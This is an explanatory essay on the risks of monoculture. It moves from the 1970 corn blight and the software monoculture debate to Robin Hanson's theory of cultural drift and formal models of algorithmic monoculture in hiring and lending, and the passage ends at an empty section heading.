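# Monoculture: Robin Hanson's Worry about a Single World Culture, and the Risks of Many Decision-Makers Sharing One Algorithm

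## What does "monoculture" mean, and why might sameness be dangerous?

Monoculture is the practice of growing a single crop, or a single variety of a crop, over a large area. The word also describes any system in which one variety has replaced many, whether of seeds, computer programs or ways of life. The opposite is a polyculture, which among decision-makers means using different and at least partly independent methods. The economist Robin Hanson argues that the world's elites now share one culture, and that harmful changes in its norms go uncorrected because it has no serious rivals. Machine-learning researchers use "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many employers, lenders or other decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. This can lower the overall quality of their decisions and can shut the same people out everywhere.

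### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two lines of plants. Workers used to pull the pollen-carrying tassels off the seed-bearing plants by hand so that those plants could not pollinate themselves. From the early 1960s, companies avoided most of this work by breeding in Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, genetic material outside the cell nucleus that leaves a plant without working pollen. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of American corn carried it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. Breeders did not know when they adopted it that it also made plants susceptible to southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that had until then done little harm in the United States.

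A new race of the fungus appeared in scattered Midwestern fields in 1969. It spread through the Southeast between February and June 1970. Winds carried its spores north, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Forecasters had expected a national crop of 4.8 billion bushels, but the harvest fell about 700 million short, or roughly 15 per cent. Drought caused part of the shortfall, and Bauer cautions that the blight's share is hard to estimate. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the cost at $1.0 billion in 1970 dollars.

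Farmers in 1970 grew many corn hybrids, but most of them shared a single component. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains that genetic uniformity does not by itself make a crop vulnerable. Nor does diversity guarantee safety. The American chestnut was genetically diverse, yet a fungus virtually destroyed it because the trees shared a weakness to it. Such cases are unusual. Crops more often become vulnerable when farmers plant similar varieties with the same resistance gene over wide areas, season after season. A pest then has only one defence to overcome, and natural selection favours any strain that overcomes it. Monoculture can therefore make an epidemic more likely as well as larger.

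Even so, the blight needed a virulent fungus and warm, damp weather as well as susceptible corn, and it was a serious epidemic for only one year. The 1971 outbreak was milder, partly because growers planted more resistant seed but mainly, in Bauer's view, because the summer was cool and dry. Textbooks have often treated the epidemic as a blunder by the seed industry, but *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that it was the unlucky result of a real advance in seed production. Farmers have an incentive to plant a uniform crop under either reading, because it pays well in most years. The National Research Council observes that they generally do not worry about vulnerability until it affects production.

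### The quarrel over Microsoft

Biologists were among those who applied the word to computing. In a 2002 letter to the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, quoted in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), they wrote that an "electronic monoculture" improves communication but also raises the risk of contagion. A year later, security experts including Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier made the same case against Microsoft in the report *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that if nearly everyone runs one company's software, one attack can reach nearly everyone.

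Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* pointed out that the experts had teamed up with a trade association whose members included Microsoft's direct competitors Sun Microsystems and Oracle. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @stake, a security firm that had done work for Microsoft. The firm disowned the report and Microsoft denied any part in his departure, according to Internet News' *Fired or Resigned?*.

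The better objections came later, some of them from a co-author. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, still thought monoculture dangerous but found the crop analogy too simple. Two computers with the same operating system sit behind different firewalls and run different antivirus programs, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected only between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also costs money and requires more expertise, and one system that experts have secured is safer than two that nobody on the staff knows well. A little diversity also adds little protection. South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of kinds of potato, whereas a company that adds a second operating system has only two, and an intruder now has two sets of flaws to try.

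This last objection depends on how a system fails. Variety can help an intruder because one weak point is often enough to get in. But the security debate does not settle the question for credit or hiring, because variety among lenders helps a loan applicant, who needs only one of them to say yes.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, went further and defended uniformity, on condition that software tools add some variety back. The two computer scientists had run a workshop in 2007 on the US Air Force's plan to put virtually identical software on its desktop machines. The workshop report, which appears in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by what they exploit:

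- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set a machine up. Uniformity helps here, since experts can build one standard set-up with care.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. Uniformity hurts, since one flaw opens every machine.
- Trust attacks exploit assumptions about which machines are safe to deal with. Diversity can hurt, since one compromised machine may expose the whole group.

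To defend against technology attacks, the workshop recommended tools that randomly rearrange the internal layout of each copy of a program, as Windows Vista already did for the operating system itself. Administrators can still manage the machines as if they were identical, but an attacker faces a different layout on each one. The protection isn't guaranteed to work, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, which is little help where the machines have to keep running.

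### The shock argument

Monoculture can be dangerous even without an attacker, as in credit scoring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compared lenders' converging methods of judging borrowers to a farm monoculture vulnerable to a single bug. When the economy changed, the methods failed together, as identical crops can when a fungus infects them.

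The shock argument is that a shared method can be dangerous even if it is more accurate on average than the methods it replaced. Its users benefit from that accuracy while conditions stay normal, but when something happens that the method cannot handle, they all go wrong at once, and nobody has a different method that still works.

When lenders make the same errors, an applicant is more likely to be wrongly rejected by all of them. Suppose ten lenders each have a 0.1 probability of wrongly rejecting a given applicant. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten do so is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If five lenders use one model and five use another, and the two models err independently, the probability is 0.01. If all ten use the same model, they make the same decision, and the probability is 0.1. The lenders are equally accurate on average in each case, and the applicant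 can expect one wrongful rejection in ten applications. But applying elsewhere helps a wrongly rejected applicant only if the next lender doesn't make the same error.

Systemic rejection means rejection by every decision-maker to whom a person applies, and the baseline of independence is the rate at which this would happen if the decisions were independent. That baseline is demanding, because even lenders with entirely separate models read the same credit files. Suppose that one applicant in twenty has a garbled record, and that each lender wrongly rejects such people with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability of about 0.058. The overall error rate is still 0.1. Yet even if the lenders' errors are otherwise independent, about 1.7 per cent of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all ten lenders. The shared model's rate of 10 per cent is about six times that figure, and a billion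 times the rate under full independence. Much of the argument over algorithmic monoculture is about which comparison is fair.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a large shared failure when it sent a faulty update to its customers' protective software and crashed their Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) cites the outage as an example of technological monoculture, in which many organizations depend on one component. The low percentage fits Schneier's point that the computing world is less uniform than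 a potato field, but the damage was large because the affected machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

Financial regulators have applied the same reasoning to AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit as a result. It also warned that trading firms with similar models might take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. No financial crisis has yet tested these claims for modern AI.

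### One algorithm, or shared parts

In 2021, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan formally defined "algorithmic monoculture" as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They also proved that, even without a shock, competing firms can end up with worse hires when they all adopt a more accurate algorithm.

Few markets match that definition exactly. Employers often buy screening software from an outside vendor, which may adjust it for each client, and they may weigh its advice against other information. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues therefore widened the term to include systems built in similar ways, for instance from the same training data or the same general-purpose model. They cite HireVue, a hiring-software vendor that counted 700 companies as clients in 2021, including more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 100, and the five to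 ten prominent vendors whose algorithms help American colleges manage enrolment. The corn of 1970 is a good analogy for this wider definition, because its many hybrids shared one component.

The change also moved attention from the firms to the people they judge. Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same individuals or groups get the same bad result from every decision-maker, more often than they would if the decisions were made separately. They kept it distinct from monoculture. The distinction is useful because hiring managers with the same prejudices can reject the same people without any software, and firms with similar software can still reach different decisions. Nearly all machine-learning systems share some parts, so we learn little from finding a monoculture under the wider definition. Researchers have to measure whether shared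 parts lead to shared rejections.

### Culture

In everyday speech "monoculture" more often refers to entertainment and taste, in two almost contradictory senses. Fortune's *The contradiction of 'monoculture'* (2026) describes critics who mourn "the monoculture", meaning the mass culture of a few programmes and songs that everybody once knew, and others who complain that everything now looks the same. Generative AI has made that second complaint easier to test. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found that people who worked with AI produced ideas, texts and designs more like one another's. The effect is small, about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334) in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). More similar wording need not mean more similar thinking, though.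 In July 2026 Burtch compared 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and found that the code grew more alike in style after ChatGPT's release. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of the programs that set a random seed, an arbitrary starting number, used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The approaches to the problems stayed about as varied as before, although contests with more AI-written code showed a slight narrowing on one of two measures. Kaggle rewards contestants for beating one another, which may keep their strategies more varied than ordinary office work would.

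Hanson uses "monoculture" to mean the deep norms and values, rather than the tastes, that elites share across the world, on matters such as how to raise children, what to respect and how to govern. An economist at George Mason University, he has developed the argument since about 2024 on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and in essays. He uses "cultural drift" to mean change in a culture's norms and values that is not steered by what helps the culture last. He calls such a change maladaptive if it tends to make the culture shrink or disappear, which is a claim about survival and not a moral judgement. Where many cultures compete, those with maladaptive norms either copy their neighbours or lose ground to them. Hanson argues that with a single elite culture, this selection pressure becomes too weak to correct mistakes. The decline can be slow, so his argument does not depend on a sudden shock.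 Like the corn story, it also raises the problem of finding a replacement. Growers could turn to resistant seed in 1971 because some was still in production, but a world with one culture may have no working alternative to copy.

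## Why does Hanson think a single world culture will decline?

Hanson starts from the view, common among researchers of cultural evolution, that people owe their success less to individual cleverness than to copying useful behaviour from one another. Cottier (2026), in *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, reports one attempt to measure the advantage, and Loh, in *Humans evolved through culture more than biology*, makes a similar case. But people can copy harmful behaviour too, so something has to remove it. Hanson argued in the Quillette essay "Beware Cultural Drift", and again in *Our Big Oops*, that natural selection among cultures did this 300 years ago but has since broken down.

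### The four conditions

In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview on the blog Nothing Human, Hanson pictures cultures as a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each way cultures can differ. Cultures in one region of this space thrive and multiply, and those outside it shrink and die. The region moves as the world changes, and the points drift too. The cloud can still follow the region if some points happen to lie where the region is going and multiply there. Whether this happens depends on four conditions.

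| Condition | Around 1700 | Today | Hanson's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each | One elite culture, or perhaps ten on a generous count | Nation-building, then a global elite |
| Selection pressure | War, famine and disease often finished off a failing culture | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates do most of the remaining selecting | Peace, wealth and health |
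| Speed of environmental change | World population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years | Economic growth |
| Internal drift | Communities tried to keep their customs | People admire those who change norms | Activism and youth movements |

Only the loss of variety is monoculture in the strict sense. Hanson says this loss began in the nineteenth century, when governments such as France's imposed a common language, market and system of measures on their peasants. That left one or two hundred national cultures, whose elites then became more alike. In *Staying Like Foragers* he describes elites around the world talking until they reach a consensus, which authorities everywhere then face pressure to follow.

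The Polar Inuit of Greenland benefited from variety among cultures. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their elders, and the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks or snow houses. They badly needed both but failed to reinvent them. Their numbers fell for decades, until they relearned the skills from another Inuit group in about 1862.

Hanson also thinks that peace and wealth keep failing cultures alive, and that growth changes the conditions that cultures have to suit. He traces the faster cultural drift to about 1900, when artists and intellectuals began to seek cultural change for its own sake and high schools brought teenagers together in large numbers. By his own count, the young win at least three-quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old. He thinks young activists rarely choose their causes by asking what would help a society last, though he doesn't think those causes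 are always bad.

### Why he exempts technology and business

Hanson thinks technology and business practice are still evolving well, because one firm can try a new machine or accounting method and others can copy it if it works. He worries about norms and laws that large groups insist on sharing. For example, only Iran allows paying organ donors, so people elsewhere cannot try it.

Hanson borrows the distinction from biology. Members of a species can differ in some traits but must share others in order to breed, and competition between species decides which shared traits survive. Hanson thinks this competition has mattered more than competition within species. He says more of today's life descends from species in small, fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rivers, than from species in large ones. He sees the same pattern in business, where industries with many small firms innovate more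 than industries with a few big ones. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he adds that most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones, and that company cultures usually get worse with age, even though managers have every incentive to stop this and can fire almost anybody.

Hanson's interviewer at Nothing Human objected that practices also spread between companies, for instance from one finance department to another. Hanson agreed that the right scale varies by behaviour. He is concerned with behaviours on which nearly the whole world conforms.

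### Selection and drift in one equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 helps to separate these causes. The illustration is not Hanson's, though philosophers have applied the equation to culture, and Lewens's *Cultural Selection* has a chapter on it. It splits the change in any trait over a generation into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in each culture, such as the number of children its norms encourage. The average of z across cultures is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average, while Δz is the change in the trait within a culture. A culture's growth, w, is the number of members it has in the next generation for each member it has now, and w̄ is the average growth. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when cultures with more of the trait tend to grow faster. E is the average over all cultures, weighted by present size.

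Suppose there are two cultures of equal size. One encourages four children and grows by half (w = 1.5), while the other encourages two and shrinks by half (w = 0.5). The average norm is three. If the norm also drifts down by 0.4 within each culture, the first term is +0.5 and the second is −0.4, so the average rises to 3.1. If the two cultures instead merge into one with a norm of three and the same drift, the first term is zero because there are no longer any differences between cultures, and the norm falls to 2.6.

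The first term is also zero if there are many cultures but they all grow at the same rate. Either monoculture or weak selection can therefore remove the correction it provides. Activism acts through the second term.

The equation does not imply that the remaining change is harmful. If people in the single culture noticed the problem and raised the norm by 0.4, it would rise to 3.4. Hanson must also assume that changes not guided by selection are bad on balance. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that he has little confidence either way about any one change, but expects a thousand unchecked changes to do harm overall. That expectation is reasonable for random changes to something that already works, but less so for changes that people make for a reason and can reverse.

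The history of innovation only partly supports Hanson. In 1548 the English government threatened to imprison people who made unauthorized changes to church ceremonies, and "innovator" remained an insult for more than two centuries, according to *When "Innovator" Was an Insult Rather Than a Compliment* (Stefanski, 2026). That fits Hanson's picture of a cautious past. But the study of more than 23,000 books that Stefanski describes also found that countries where hostility to innovation faded earlier or further usually produced more notable scientists and inventors. Hanson's answer, the title of a post from 29 September 2026, is "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". An inventor soon learns whether a machine works, but a society may take generations to learn what a new marriage norm does.

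### Random drift and the return to forager habits

Hanson thinks culture can drift randomly away from customs that used to work, and can also drift predictably back toward the habits of our forager ancestors. Farming societies, in his view, had to train people out of those habits, and now that selection is weak the training is wearing off. In *Our Big Oops* he suggests that this is why people now travel more, have more free time and more sexual partners, and favour democracy. It would also explain why they fight, work and worship less, have fewer children, and show less self-control and less taste for dominating others. Many readers will like many of these changes, but Hanson is judging only how they affect a culture's survival.

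The return to forager habits fits poorly with Hanson's own definition of drift. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that people may have evolved to behave differently when they are rich, and that he doesn't count such built-in responses as drift. Yet he also says that we have become more forager-like because we feel rich and safe, which sounds like one of those responses. It could still be maladaptive if it evolved in conditions very different from ours. But then wealth would be the cause, and a world of many rich cultures would return to forager habits too.

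### Falling birth rates

Low fertility is Hanson's main evidence, and it also led him to the theory. He first noticed that a shrinking population might stop innovating. He then found about half a dozen cultural trends behind the fall in births, wondered why they all pushed in the same direction, and proposed cultural drift as the explanation. Because he devised the theory to explain the fall in fertility, that fall can't count as a successful prediction. He also lists rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated law, and overspending on schools and medicine, but he is less sure of these.

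Fertility has clearly fallen. The United Nations put the world rate at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below about 2.1, the rate that keeps a population steady, and South Korea was at 0.75. The UN projects that world population will peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion.

Hanson bases his claim that fewer people will mean less innovation on a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas come from people. If a population shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever, the total number of years that people will live from now on is only about 100 times the present population. Total research is therefore finite too, and living standards level off. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay by Hanson's interviewer, finds this the weakest part of the argument and notes that Jones himself wrote that his results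 "are not a forecast". It also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, who think universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation depend less on population size. Boyd would worry more about a population of 100,000 than about one in the billions. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Better institutions could certainly delay the slowdown, since only a small share of people do research today and that share can grow, but it cannot keep growing for ever to make up for a shrinking population.

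### Will the Amish inherit the earth?

Hanson forecasts a slow decline like the Roman Empire's. Population would fall first, then the economy, then innovation, then liberal values. He doesn't expect extinction. Small, insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would replace today's culture. In time they too would grow rich, form a monoculture and decline.

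He puts the Amish at 400,000 and says they have doubled every twenty years for over a century. At that rate, they would reach 8.3 billion, Loh's figure for the world population, after a little over 14 doublings, or 287 years. Hanson's "few centuries" in *Our Big Oops* is therefore about right, but the two further centuries he mentions in the interview are too few, because ten doublings would make about 410 million Amish, or 5 per cent of today's world population. If the Amish grew by half every twenty years instead of doubling, they would need about 490 years to reach 8.3 billion.

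Hanson's precedent for the growth he projects for the Amish is the early Christians, who by his account doubled every twenty years for three centuries. Those fifteen doublings would multiply a group almost 33,000 times, enough to turn a small sect into a large population. But the Christians grew largely by converting their neighbours, while the Amish grow by having many children and keeping most of them in the church. They would therefore have to stay apart from the surrounding society even as they became a large part of it. One reader of *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a 2024 talk by Hanson, suggested that a growing Amish population would split and that some branches would rediscover liberal values. Hanson admits that his projection is naive but still thinks it more likely than any other specific future.

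### Is there one world culture?

Surveys, however, suggest that countries' values have grown further apart, at least among the public. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, compared answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, as rich Western countries moved away from the rest, although neighbouring countries became more alike. The economist Nathan Nunn also finds remarkable variation in beliefs and values around the world, and De Block (2022), in *Culture and Cognitive Science*, describes differences between groups in thought as well as behaviour.

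Hanson can reply that these findings mostly concern whole populations, while his claim is about elites. He also says people overrate the variety they see. They celebrate different foods, clothes and holidays, but they increasingly agree on how to marry and how many children to have. Even ten cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands.

The reply about elites is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why birth rates have fallen in countries whose professed values were moving apart. Either the norms that affect fertility, such as long schooling and late marriage, have converged while others diverged, or something other than a shared culture is lowering birth rates. City living, contraception and women's wages are obvious candidates. Hanson's theory depends on those norms having converged, and a survey of elites' norms on family life would test this better than general surveys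 of values.

### Was selection ever fast enough?

Some scientists doubt that selection between groups explains much. When the psychologist Steven Pinker criticised the idea, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich defended it as a modelling tool that helps researchers separate the parts of a selective process, much as the Price equation does. That defence does not settle how strong selection between groups is.

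Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used records of how often local groups in New Guinea died out to estimate that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by cultural group selection. At that rate, selection could barely have kept up with Hanson's world of 1700, whose economy took a thousand years to double. It could not keep up with an economy that doubles every twenty years, however many cultures there were. On these figures, fast growth is a bigger problem for cultural evolution than monoculture.

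Nunn describes a similar difficulty without appealing to monoculture or activism. Following tradition can be effective, but traditions change slowly, so they may no longer suit people when the world changes. On this account, part of our trouble is that culture changes too little.

The best defence of Hanson here is that groups also copy one another, which works much faster than groups dying out. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that by 1870 the world's nation states had seen Britain's success and were rushing to copy it, which is why people everywhere wear suits and play football. If copying is the main mechanism, monoculture matters more, because copying requires a more successful neighbour who does things differently. Each round of successful copying also reduces the variety available for the next.

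### Bad for whom?

If the Amish replaced today's elites, selection would be working again. The LessWrong post therefore asks from whose point of view this would be a problem. Hanson asks his listeners to look at their culture from outside, but the losses he mentions, such as liberality and innovation, are losses only by the standards of people inside it. He could perhaps simply say that liberal societies have too few children and illiberal ones have many.

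Hanson replied in the comments that this was the idea. He said people value things about their culture that a very different successor would discard, just as Romans who loved their own culture had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. The outside view is meant to make them notice the threat. This reply concedes most of the objection. *Our Big Oops* answers more broadly that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. This argument will persuade people who care about their descendants several centuries from now, but Hanson accepts that many don't. The interviewer recalls a conversation in which Henrich responded to Hanson's forecast of collapse by saying that civilizations always collapse.

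Wanting to save parts of a culture from selection is in tension with complaining that selection no longer works. Hanson's solution is for people to pick the few things they care about most, which for him include open inquiry, and combine them with habits that help a culture last.

### Remedies and their costs

Hanson considers several ways to restore the old conditions and likes none of them much. Dividing the world into many insular groups would bring variety back, but it would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. More poverty, war and disease would strengthen selection but would obviously hurt people. Higher birth rates might revive both competition and poverty.

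*Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes other obstacles to milder measures. Governments could subsidize unusual communities, but the children would drift back to the mainstream unless the communities were insular, and most people call insular communities cults. National laws leave little room for local experiments, and earlier attempts by states to engineer culture often ended terribly. Hanson would also let markets into areas such as education and child-rearing. Critics object that investors are short-sighted, which Hanson blames on laws that stop foundations from reinvesting all their returns indefinitely. If foundations could do so, he argues, their growing funds would push interest rates down until investors cared about profits in the distant future.

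Hanson thinks AI could replace the missing workers and keep innovation going if human-level AI becomes cheap before the decline has gone too far. He doubts that it will come in time, but recent progress has made that doubt hard to defend. Replacing workers would sustain growth but would not stop cultural drift. He says AI could also restore selection among cultures, but only if AIs were free to evolve their own cultures independently of ours. Systems that companies train on human writing and correct according to human norms do not meet that condition.

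In his latest posts, Hanson looks for a substitute for the old kind of selection. In "Directed Culture Trials" (15 October 2026), he wrote that civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless we find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. On 26 October he discussed earlier writers on deliberate cultural change, including the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Such trials will need a measure of success that gives results within years, and picking one is risky. In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) blames the loss of variety on too much selection, because people who compete on convenient stand-ins for their real goals all end up doing the same things. A trial that used next year's birth rate to measure success could easily go wrong in the same way.

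## Can firms do worse by all adopting a better algorithm?

A hiring market is simple enough for theorists to compare sameness with variety exactly, whereas nobody can rerun history with several elite cultures instead of one. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing a more accurate algorithm can lead two firms to make worse hires.

### Two firms and a shared ranking

In the model, two firms each hire one worker from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can either have its own staff rank the candidates, independently of the other firm's staff, or buy a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate but gives every customer the same list. A randomly chosen firm hires first and takes the top candidate on its list. The other firm then takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.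 Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

The firm that hires first always does better with the more accurate ranking. The firm that hires second may not, because a shared list leaves it with the runner-up, whereas its own list would give it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan identify two conditions under which this difference matters enough to cause harm.

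They call one of them a preference for the first position. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates that π puts first and second. The condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

The condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list is still better on average than the runner-up on that list. This is not obvious, because the disagreement suggests that the top candidate may be a mistake. If the condition holds, the firm hiring second prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one. The two differ in expected value only when the independent ranking has a different favourite, who is still available after the first firm hires.

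The other condition is a preference for weaker competition. Let σ now be a more accurate ranking, and let π and τ be less accurate ones. Write π₁^(−σ₁) for the value of the top candidate in π once the favourite of σ has gone. The condition is

E[π₁^(−σ₁)] < E[π₁^(−τ₁)]

A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates tend to remain.

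Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in Theorem 1 that if both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other firm does, even though social welfare would be higher if both relied on their staff.

A firm whose rival relies on staff will choose the algorithm, because it is more accurate than the firm's own staff and just as independent of the rival. If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm's choice depends on how accurate the algorithm is. The firm would prefer its staff if the algorithm were only as accurate as people, by the preference for the first position, and would prefer the algorithm if it were nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. At that point, two firms using the algorithm produce the same total value as a staff-picked first hire plus a staff-picked second hire made after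 a rival using the algorithm. If both firms used staff, the first hire would be worth the same, but the second would be worth more because it would follow a weaker competitor. If the algorithm then improves slightly, both firms strictly prefer it, but they still produce less total value than if both used staff.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road can slow everybody down because each driver has good reason to use it.

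### Three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0

The Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings, makes the effect easy to calculate. In this model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and φ is the accuracy. With three candidates and an accuracy of 2, the correct ranking is twice as likely as one with a single pair reversed and eight times as likely as the complete reverse. The best candidate comes first 57 per cent of the time. An algorithm with an accuracy of 2.2 raises this to 60 per cent.

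Suppose the candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The expected values are then:

| Who ranks the candidates | First hire | Second hire | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at both firms | 1.429 | 1.054 | 1.241 |
| The algorithm at both firms | 1.478 | 1.000 | 1.239 |
| Staff at one, the algorithm at the other | 1.453 | 1.056 | 1.254 |

If only one firm uses the algorithm, it expects 1.282 and its rival expects 1.227. A firm therefore gains by switching to the algorithm, from 1.241 to 1.282 if its rival uses staff and from 1.227 to 1.239 if its rival has already switched. Both switch, and each then expects 1.239, down from 1.241 when both used staff.

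The shared algorithm improves the first hire by 0.049 and worsens the second by 0.054. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to rely on its staff, but neither firm wants to be the one without the algorithm.

The loss is only about 0.2 per cent, and it occurs only when the algorithm is slightly better than people. With human accuracy at 2, both firms adopt the algorithm and lose by it only if its accuracy is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, one firm would rather keep its staff when the other has switched. Above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

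### How general is the result?

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that Mallows rankings always meet both conditions, whatever the candidates are worth. Other kinds of error give less consistent results. If each firm sees a candidate's true value plus a random error, the conditions hold for three candidates when the errors are Gaussian (a bell curve) or Laplacian (a sharper peak and fatter tails). In one Gaussian case, with three candidates whose values average zero, the shared algorithm reduced welfare by about 4 per cent.

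With Laplacian errors and 15 candidates, however, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate one of its own. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description of rankings, sharing has no effect. That model builds a list by repeatedly drawing the next candidate from those who remain, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Once the first firm has hired someone, taking the next candidate on its list is therefore statistically the same as taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on a new list.

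The effect can also occur with more than two firms, though again it may be tiny. In an example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that losses like these could persist unnoticed because nothing visibly goes wrong. That is plausible, but it also means an employer would have little reason to give up a cheap algorithm to avoid them.

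### Many firms and the best of many scores

The advantage of variety can become much larger when there are many employers. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms and fewer jobs than applicants, in which applicants also have preferences among the firms. Each firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value v plus an error X. Under monoculture every firm has the same error for a given applicant, and under polyculture each firm makes its own. Peng and Garg look for a stable matching, one in which no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they have. Every firm then has the same cutoff score, and an applicant gets a job if

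- under monoculture, v + X > P_mono;
- under polyculture, v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P_poly.

Here m is the number of firms and P is the cutoff, which is higher under polyculture because applicants have more chances at a good score. The same number of people get jobs in both cases, but who gets them differs.

Polyculture works well here if an applicant's luckiest error is predictable. In Peng and Garg's simulations, errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A single error has a standard deviation of 0.29, so it can easily put a weak applicant ahead of a strong one. But the largest of 25 such errors averages 0.46, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Nearly all applicants get about the same boost from their luckiest score, so those with the highest true values rank highest. As the number of firms grows, the hires approach the best possible set even though the firms share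 no information, whereas adding firms under monoculture makes no difference.

This result requires errors with light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, as in a Gaussian distribution. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, proved that long-tailed errors have the opposite effect. Firms occasionally overrate an applicant enormously, and with enough firms, the jobs go to applicants overrated in this way. In the limit, every applicant has the same chance of a job, whatever their true value. Exponential errors fall in between, and in a simulation the quality of the matches hardly changed as the number of colleges grew. Peng and Garg compare the market to a teacher who judges students by their best test score instead of their average. An average over many tests would reveal ability even if large errors were fairly common, but the best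 score might not.

Peng and Garg also tested the prediction with machine-learning models. They used 2018 census data from Texas and counted applicants as valuable if their income was above a threshold. They trained 45 models, each on a different pair of the ten available facts about a person, and kept the 20 most accurate. They then drew 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy and simulated five firms with 1,000 jobs each. In 47 of the 50 sets, firms using five different models hired a larger number of valuable applicants than firms sharing any one of those models. With data from California, this happened in only 19 sets, though in 44 sets the firms using different models did better than the average result from sharing one. Peng and Garg suggest that the models' errors in California may not have had light enough tails. The design also favours variety, because each model used only two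 of the ten facts, and real employers would seldom ignore the other eight.

Successful applicants do better under monoculture, because an applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at every firm and can take a job at their favourite. Under polyculture, many successful applicants have to settle for a lower choice. Applicants also benefit more from sending extra applications under polyculture, since each one is another chance at a high score. Peng and Garg note that American students who sent 15 or more college applications through the Common App in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. But monoculture hurts some strong applicants, because one bad score can keep them out of every firm.

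### A limit on the damage

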